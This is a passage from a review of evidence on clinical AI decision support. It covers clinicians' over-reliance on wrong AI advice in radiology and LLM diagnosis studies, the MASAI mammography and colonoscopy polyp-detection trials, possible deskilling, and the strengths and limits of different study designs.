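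These percentages compare reading with right advice to reading with wrong advice, not reading with the AI to reading without it. Right advice presumably raised the first figure in each pair, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers overstates how much worse they did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

A 30% error rate inflates the total harm from wrong advice, and the usual objection is that no hospital would use a system that is wrong that often. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be 11 points lower than with advice that was always right. If 1% of the advice were wrong, and they followed wrong advice just as readily, their accuracy would be 0.4 points lower.

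Whether 30% is unrealistic depends on the kind of error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled the results of Transpara, a commercial system, on real screening mammograms. At the highest threshold analysed, Transpara missed a cancer in 0.12% of examinations and raised a false alarm in 10.8%. At the lowest, the figures were 0.02% and 71.8%. False alarms can therefore be as common as the errors in the experiment, or more common. Misses are far rarer, but mainly because cancer is rare. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, a miss rate of 0.12% means that a fifth of the cancers are missed.

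A high error rate could also make radiologists more careful than they would be in practice. A radiologist who has just noticed three bad suggestions has a reason to check the next one, whereas a radiologist in a screening programme might go for weeks without seeing an obvious error. So although the experiment exaggerates the total harm, it may understate how readily radiologists would follow any single wrong suggestion.

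### Wrong advice from language models

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had to look at the AI's rating. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who could choose whether to look at the AI's advice. In mid-2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

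The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the flawed-advice group's reasoning score was about 28 points lower on the three cases with flawed advice. The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

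The trial shows that flawed LLM advice can still mislead doctors who have had training. It can't show whether training helps, since all the doctors had received it, or whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, since both groups had an LLM.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* provides a better comparison. In this trial, 13 Spanish family doctors spoke with 260 virtual patients played by an LLM, with cases chosen for their difficulty. A second system listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but in 120 consultations the doctor could not see its output. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestion.

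| First diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Not all of the 57% reflects over-reliance, because 40% of doctors' first diagnoses matched the AI's error when it was hidden (right-hand column), presumably because some cases mislead doctors and models alike. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so the trial can't rule out that visible errors had no effect.

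If the estimates are roughly right, the doctors were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong. The doctors still did better overall, because the suggestions were right in 62% of the consultations. The share of consultations in which a doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. The doctors without the assistant were not allowed any reference material, which probably made the gain look larger than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

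Wrong advice can change how doctors manage a patient even when it doesn't change how they read the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents (doctors in specialist training) on breast images accompanied by misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases in which residents rated the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, an effect that image ratings alone would not have shown.

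There is less evidence from real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, the researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. They consider this strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. The result counts against wholesale copying, but the analysis compared notes in general, which would hardly change if a few doctors accepted a few bad suggestions.

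### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

In these experiments, doctors had to catch errors from the case itself, but a clinician who uses a tool for months can also learn from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this kind of learning with 223 people recruited online who said they were physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

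Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

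Physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. If they had treated the 30 "low" patients at the higher rate, about ten more would have received the drug and about five more would have recovered. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

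Physicians gave the drug to "high" patients more often, which made the labels look true. As a result, about 65% of "high" patients recovered, compared with 48% of "low" patients. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. A typical physician treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, so chance alone could shift the difference between their recovery rates by 28 points in either direction. The physicians' ratings differed by 18.5 points. A physician who began with good reason to trust the labels would not have seen enough evidence to reject them, so the first experiment is rather weak evidence of a failure to learn.

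In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. They had seen roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at about the same rate, which is enough to rule out a large effect.

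The AI may not have caused most of that mistake. In both experiments, the rating for "high" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so physicians may have reported that figure and ignored the untreated patients. The labels explain the gap between the two ratings better than they explain the belief that the drug worked. Neither experiment had a group without labels. Members of the public had also behaved similarly in the team's earlier study, which did not present the classification as AI-based.

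Vinas and colleagues accept that some of the behaviour could be reasonable. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These participants knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. How often they used the drug did not detectably depend on how reliable they considered the AI.

### Which radiologists wrong predictions harm

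If some clinicians were much more vulnerable to wrong advice than others, hospitals could withhold the tool from them or train them first. Inexperienced clinicians may be the most vulnerable, since inexperienced readers' performance fell the most in both the mammogram and the aneurysm experiments, but those experiments had only 27 and nine readers.

A separate analysis covered 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists gave the algorithm about a quarter of its proper weight. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and skill, measured as accuracy without the algorithm, all failed to predict who did better with the algorithm and who did worse.

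The size of the algorithm's error mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 percentage points of the reference answer, radiologists' own error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 24.3). Errors that large were very rare, occurring in 371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size. Moderate underestimates even went with slightly better readings, perhaps because they led radiologists whose own estimates were too high to lower them.

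This conflicts with the smaller experiments less than it seems to, because the analysis measured each radiologist's net gain over all cases. A junior radiologist who follows the algorithm more closely than a senior colleague does may gain more from its good predictions, lose more from its bad ones, and end up with the same net result.

The analysis also identified a statistical reason why the least accurate radiologists will seem to gain the most from the algorithm. A radiologist who happens to have a bad day without it will probably do better next time, with or without help. When the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and gain on another, the apparent link between lower skill and larger gain disappeared. The copilot trial reported that the weakest quarter of its doctors gained 35 percentage points while the strongest quarter gained nothing, but it calculated both skill and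 gain from the same unassisted consultations. The trial report presents this result as a hypothesis, which seems right.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation might let a clinician see where the AI went wrong, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing. A review of 45 studies, summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that explanations can increase trust in both right and wrong recommendations.

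*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of explanation among 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The ranges below cover both cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones.

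| Form of output | First diagnosis right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning.

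Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 15 for the bare diagnosis, and one extra right answer could raise a group's accuracy by up to five percentage points. In the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the output was right.

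The ranked list is the clearest warning of over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. But the list's first answer was wrong more often than the other formats' answers, and the additional errors may have been unusually plausible.

Marks on an image may do more to help radiologists notice the AI's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The team shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings. When they read the image first and then saw the rating, they gave up a correct answer in 33.9% of such cases, which the team calls anchoring. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI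 reduced these figures to 17.8% and 17.2%.

That is a large reduction, but practice may account for some of it, because the heatmap session came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time. The alterations were also small enough that a radiologist might sometimes have chosen the altered category without AI.

Another option is to tell doctors how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, other LLMs may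 be better at spotting errors that researchers inserted than errors they would have made themselves.

### Malpractice suits as a reason to defer

A doctor who thinks the AI is wrong may still follow it for fear of a lawsuit. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on an experiment published in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. People acting as jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

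Such an incentive lowers the threshold for following a flag. In the earlier example, a true alert brought a benefit of 10 and a false one did harm of 1, so the threshold was a PPV of about 9%. A doctor who values avoiding a lawsuit at another 10 will follow flags when more than 1 in 21, or 5%, are correct. When the PPV is between 5% and 9%, the doctor orders scans that protect the doctor but do patients more harm than good. Bernstein also warns of defensive medicine. This doctor need not believe the AI, so training in how to judge its output would not change the decision.

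The jurors' verdicts could also affect errors of omission. If a radiologist who misses a cancer is less likely to lose in court when the AI missed it too, radiologists have slightly less reason to keep searching after the AI finds nothing.

It is unknown how strongly this influences doctors. The experiment measured the opinions of mock jurors, whose decisions had no real consequences, rather than doctors' behaviour, and there are few precedents for such cases. The jurors were also less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. In other work, Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but it takes time that many doctors do not have. The American Medical Association is asking for laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients and that require developers to carry insurance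 and publish performance data.

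## Breast screening and colonoscopy: results in trials and in routine use

Since the late 1990s, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and many endoscopists now use software that marks polyps during colonoscopy. Researchers in both fields have compared very large numbers of examinations with and without the software, in trials and in routine use, so these fields are good places to check whether a benefit measured in trials also appears in routine use.

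### The first computer-aided mammography

The older software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The radiologist read the mammogram first, then switched on the marks, looked again at each marked spot and decided whether to change the reading. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first product in 1998. The evidence came mainly from tests on old mammograms, in which the software marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Most American clinics later adopted CAD.

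Two large studies of routine use found no gain, though neither assigned women at random. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared American clinics before and after they introduced CAD, using data on more than 220,000 women. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the clinics found hardly any more cancers. Lehman and colleagues (2015) largely answered the objection that radiologists were still getting used to the software by studying digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when CAD was familiar. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD. Those who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it had lower sensitivity when they used it, perhaps because they searched the unmarked areas less carefully.

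The low positive predictive value (PPV) of the marks probably contributed. Suppose the software puts two marks on the average woman's mammogram and correctly marks four of the five cancers among 1,000 women. A radiologist then has to dismiss about 500 false marks for each correct one, and many of the correct marks will be on cancers the radiologist has already seen.

Tests on collected cases can also make software look more useful than it is, because radiologists behave differently in them. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI in breast imaging, describes one such test of a modern product, in which radiologists' specificity was 77% without the software and 79% with it. In a Swedish screening programme, specificity was 98.5%. Test cases are often harder than ordinary ones, but radiologists who would have called back nearly a quarter of healthy women were probably also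 using a lower threshold than they would at work. *ESR Essentials* also cites a review in which AI alone did better than radiologists in such tests (AUC 0.87 versus 0.81) but only matched the readings that radiologists had originally made in screening programmes. If tests understate how well radiologists perform unaided, the software has more room to help in them than it will have in a clinic.

### The MASAI trial

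The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer kind of software in a different role. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

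The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
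| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading did not lead to many more of these cancers. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out the 20% increase the team had set as the limit, but doesn't show that AI made interval cancers rarer.

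The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many interval cancers appear later. Screening in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about seven extra cancers found for each interval cancer apparently avoided. Some of the other six would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis).

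*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes a more favourable view. It considers the extra cancers a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, since invasive cancers are usually worth finding early, but we would also expect more small cancers without spread if some of the extra cases were overdiagnosed. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

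The saving in work is much clearer. In interim results from the first 80,033 women, the number of readings fell by 44.3%, almost exactly what the reading rule implies. If one radiologist reads 90 of 100 examinations and two read the other ten, the total is 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

### Better models or a better workflow

The older CAD marks gave radiologists extra work on every mammogram. MASAI's workflow removed the second reading from about nine in ten examinations and kept it for those in which cancer was most likely. Unlike with CAD, radiologists had to let one person's reading stand for most women because the AI had rated them low-risk. The AI also gave each examination an overall score, so radiologists knew which ones needed the most attention.

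The score is far more informative than the old CAD marks. In a Norwegian sample, the Transpara version used in MASAI gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found. If the share was similar in Sweden, roughly one woman in 18 with that score had a cancer that radiologists could find, compared with one cancer per 500 marks in the CAD example. The workflow depended on a good model, because a poor one would have sent many more of the cancers to single reading.

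MASAI introduced the software and the new workflow together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which a single radiologist read each mammogram with AI support, much like the old CAD arrangement but with a modern model. Detection was 13.8% higher with AI (5.70 versus 5.01 cancers per 1,000 women), with no significant change in how many women were called back. This suggests that a better model can help even when the workflow is old, although the study was not randomised.

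In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study covered by the same meta-analysis, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Detection was about the same as with two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), whereas it rose by 29% in MASAI. A good model therefore doesn't bring a large gain in every workflow, although the two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different software and designs.

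Improving the models further may not help much. *Performance across different versions* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to nearly the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). Several competing products have almost identical AUCs of about 0.93. The study suggests that standalone accuracy may have reached a plateau, and that the remaining challenge is combining the software with radiologists.

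Results from routine screening also look good so far. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and about the same share of women were recalled for more tests. Women were not randomly assigned to screening with or without AI, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of these gains. But non-randomised studies of CAD, the older software, found no benefit, so the contrast between the two is fairly convincing.

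### Polyp detection in trials and in routine use

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software draws a box around possible polyps on the live video and often plays a sound.

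In randomised trials, the software usually raises the ADR. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two trials, one by Repici and colleagues (685 patients) and one by Wang and colleagues (1,058 patients). Both found large gains. *Colorectal Cancer*, a broad review of the disease, cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 participants in which the ADR was 20% higher in relative terms with the software.

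Early studies of routine use were disappointing. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-month trial of the software in Stanford's largest outpatient unit. Doctors received basic training and encouragement to use it, but there was no other effort to change how they worked. They used it in 97.2% of eligible examinations, but the adenoma detection rate (ADR) did not rise. *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* (Hassan, Maselli and Repici, 2024), a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies, found no improvement overall, though the results varied widely and the certainty of the evidence was very low.

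A study much larger than Stanford's did find a benefit in routine use. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected American veterans' facilities that received the software with 97 that did not, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

| Study | ADR without the software | ADR with the software |
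|---|---|---|
| Repici's trial | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Wang's trial | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Stanford, before and after | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| Veterans' facilities, before and after | 50.7% | 54.9% |

At the veterans' facilities without the software, the ADR fell from 51.8% to 51.1% over the same period. The gain was therefore about 5 percentage points, compared with 9 and 14 in the two trials. Doctors could choose whether to switch the software on, and the study did not record when they did, so the effect may have been larger in examinations that used it.

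The Stanford result conflicts with the others less than the table suggests. The odds of finding an adenoma were 14% higher with the software, compared with Stanford units that did not have it, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 17% lower to 56% higher. That range includes the 22% higher odds in the veterans' study. It also includes the average gain in the trials, a 20% relative rise from 40% to 48%, which is equivalent to about 38% higher odds. The Stanford data rule out a gain as large as Repici's (79% higher odds), but they were too few to distinguish the trials' average gain from no gain.

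Randomised trials don't always show a benefit either, so the mixed results can't be explained simply as success in trials and failure in routine use. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* describes a trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test. The software raised neither the ADR nor the detection of advanced growths (34.8% with it, 34.6% without). The Hospitalist reports no significant gain in a trial of another product, EndoVigilant, particularly in community practice. By contrast, MDedge reports that more adenomas were found with AI in COLO-DETECT, a British trial designed to resemble routine practice.

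### Explanations for the smaller gains

Ladabaum and colleagues suspect that the way doctors moved the camera partly explains the difference between trials and routine use. The software can draw boxes only around polyps the camera shows, and much of the bowel wall lies behind folds. Doctors in the trials knew whether the software was on and what the researchers hoped to find, so they may have exposed the wall more carefully when it was on. In routine use, the software might give doctors a false sense of security, and a doctor who inspects less of the wall could miss as many additional polyps as the software helps find. Doctors might also dismiss a correct box, or a real polyp that had no box.

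The team then surveyed the 24 Stanford doctors before they learned the trial's result, and 22 answered (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*). Of these, 81% trusted the software to detect polyps and 72% wanted it for all of their colonoscopies, so mistrust does not seem to explain the trial's negative result. But many found the software irritating. Twelve had switched off the sound, and the most frequent complaint in the survey comments was that it marked bubbles and other harmless things.

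Only two doctors thought the software had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. After learning the result, 62% of those surveyed agreed that it might not have found many extra polyps. Doctors with a high adenoma detection rate were more likely to think that colleagues had inspected the bowel wall less carefully when using the software. Nearly half had earlier said that the software improved their own inspection, so these impressions can't establish whether doctors became less careful.

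Some explanations fit the veterans' study badly. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the software helped doctors at every level, even those who had started with an ADR above 65%. Skilled doctors should have gained less if they had no room to improve. Half of the 124 doctors surveyed said the software raised too many false alarms, yet the ADR still rose, so false alarms may annoy doctors without cancelling the benefit. The time doctors spent inspecting the bowel did not change detectably, but that is weak evidence of how well they inspected it.

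The same article reports that 55% of doctors with an ADR below 40% rose to at least 40% once they had the software, compared with 20% at facilities without it. The difference of 35 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the software's contribution.

A higher ADR may also matter less when software produces it. In Repici's trial, the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, most of which never become cancer. The veterans' study found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected and no clear gain in detecting sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of newer detection methods, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. A large European trial is testing this, according to Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection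 across all skill levels* (2026).

### Loss of skill

Using a tool can also cause a lasting fall in how well clinicians perform without it, often called deskilling. This differs from over-reliance, which concerns how much weight a clinician gives to output on the screen. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 30% of patients alone and 36% with software. A year later, the doctor still finds them in 36% with the software but in only 25% without it. This doctor has lost skill without showing any over-reliance in the assisted examinations, and patients lose nothing until the software is switched off or fails. Another doctor might over-rely on the software, following its wrong boxes every day, and still perform as well as ever without it.

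The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study at four Polish centres of 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which they used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

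The ADR in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the doctors probably missed mainly smaller growths.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. They also argue that this effect could exaggerate the benefit in trials where the same doctors alternate between working with and without AI, because their unaided results would be worse than before they started using it. This might have inflated some earlier results, but it can't explain the veterans' study, whose comparison facilities had not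 received the software.

The main objection to the Polish study is that it had no comparison centres, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the adenoma detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani argues that the heavier workload could have caused the drop, and doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months. The mix of patients may also have changed, and the team could adjust for this only in part because the records lacked the reason for more than a third of the examinations.

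The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Their ADR was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% of the earlier period, though that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, this software had raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms, which would have brought 28.4% to about 34%. The Polish figures would be possible without any loss of skill if a change in patients or workload lowered detection on all days and AI gave a modest benefit. They would also be possible if AI had made doctors less attentive on all days.

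The drop also varied between endoscopists and centres. The ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's result is compatible with no change. The ADR fell most at the centres where it was initially highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good first period could explain some of this.

Even if AI caused the drop, "skill reallocation" may be a better name for it than "loss of skill". Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer this term in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. On this view, doctors practise a task less once a tool reliably does it, and give more attention to other parts of the work, such as exposing the bowel wall. The Polish study did not record the time spent on inspection, so it can't show whether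 attention moved elsewhere or fell overall.

### Later studies of unaided detection

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using detection software. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

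| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 31% lower odds lies outside this range. For the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill, because the third phase came about 17 months after the first on average.

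The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors no longer had the software in the last phase, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once the software is removed. If so, it would be more like a habit of waiting for the software's boxes than a loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

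A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), had a setup closer to the Polish one. It followed one centre from 2021 to 2023 with the software in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. Their detection without the software did not decline, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors with a high ADR improved. Other improvements over the three years could have offset a loss, but the study is still evidence against a large one. The Polish result remains a warning, but later studies have not confirmed it.

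Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. An editorial on the veterans' study, which Calafiore quotes, warns that trainees could come to rely on the software, hiding their weaknesses until it is removed. The little evidence available points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with the software later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

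## How to measure these effects in studies

The Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate could reflect lost skill, a heavier workload or different patients. Without comparison centres, nobody can tell which. Many results about diagnostic software are disputed because the study's design similarly left several explanations open.

### What each design can reveal

| Design | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
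|---|---|---|
| Standalone test on past cases | The algorithm's accuracy on those cases | Whether clinicians would change any decision |
| Silent running on current patients | Local PPV, number of alerts, how often staff had already acted | How staff respond to the output |
| Reader study | Unaided and assisted accuracy on the same images | Behaviour at work, where disease is rarer and mistakes have consequences |
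| Vignette trial | The effect of advice, including deliberately wrong advice | How clinicians gather the facts, and what happens to patients |
| Before-and-after study | Whether results changed in routine use | Whether the tool caused the change |
| Trial randomised by patient | The effect of showing the output for some of a clinician's patients | The effect of using the tool for all of them |
| Trial randomised by clinician | The effect of regular use by that clinician | Effects that spread through colleagues or shared resources |
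| Trial randomised by site | The effect of introducing the tool on a whole ward or in a whole hospital | Small effects, unless there are many sites |

In silent running, the tool processes current patients' records but staff don't see its output. The hospital can then see how many alerts to expect before staff have to answer any. Silent running also gives a less biased estimate of accuracy than live use does, because visible alerts can change which patients later count as ill.

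Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic sees. If half of the images show cancer, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 90%, meaning that 90% of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 1%, only about 8% are correct. Readers who learn to trust the flags in the study will therefore expect them to be correct far more often than they are in the clinic.

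Most randomised evidence comes from artificial settings. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, 149 of them in medicine, and found that 206 used laboratory tasks or vignettes. These artificial trials can deliberately include wrong advice from the algorithm, which would be unethical with real patients, but nobody interrupts the participants, who rarely use the tool for long. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each.

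### Contamination between groups

When researchers randomise patients, the same clinician often treats people in both groups. What the clinician learns from the patients with alerts can then affect the care of those without, a problem called contamination or spillover. In the 2021 kidney-injury trial, for example, a typical alert reached seven clinicians, any of whom might also have been treating usual-care patients.

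When a trial shows alerts for only some of each doctor's patients, contamination between the groups can make the tool's benefit look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose doctors order a needed test for 50% of patients without the tool and for 70% with its alerts. If the alerts also remind them to check their other patients, the rate for those patients might rise to 60%, and the measured gain would be 10 points instead of 20. If the doctors instead start waiting for an alert before checking, the rate might fall to 40%, and the measured gain would be 30 points.

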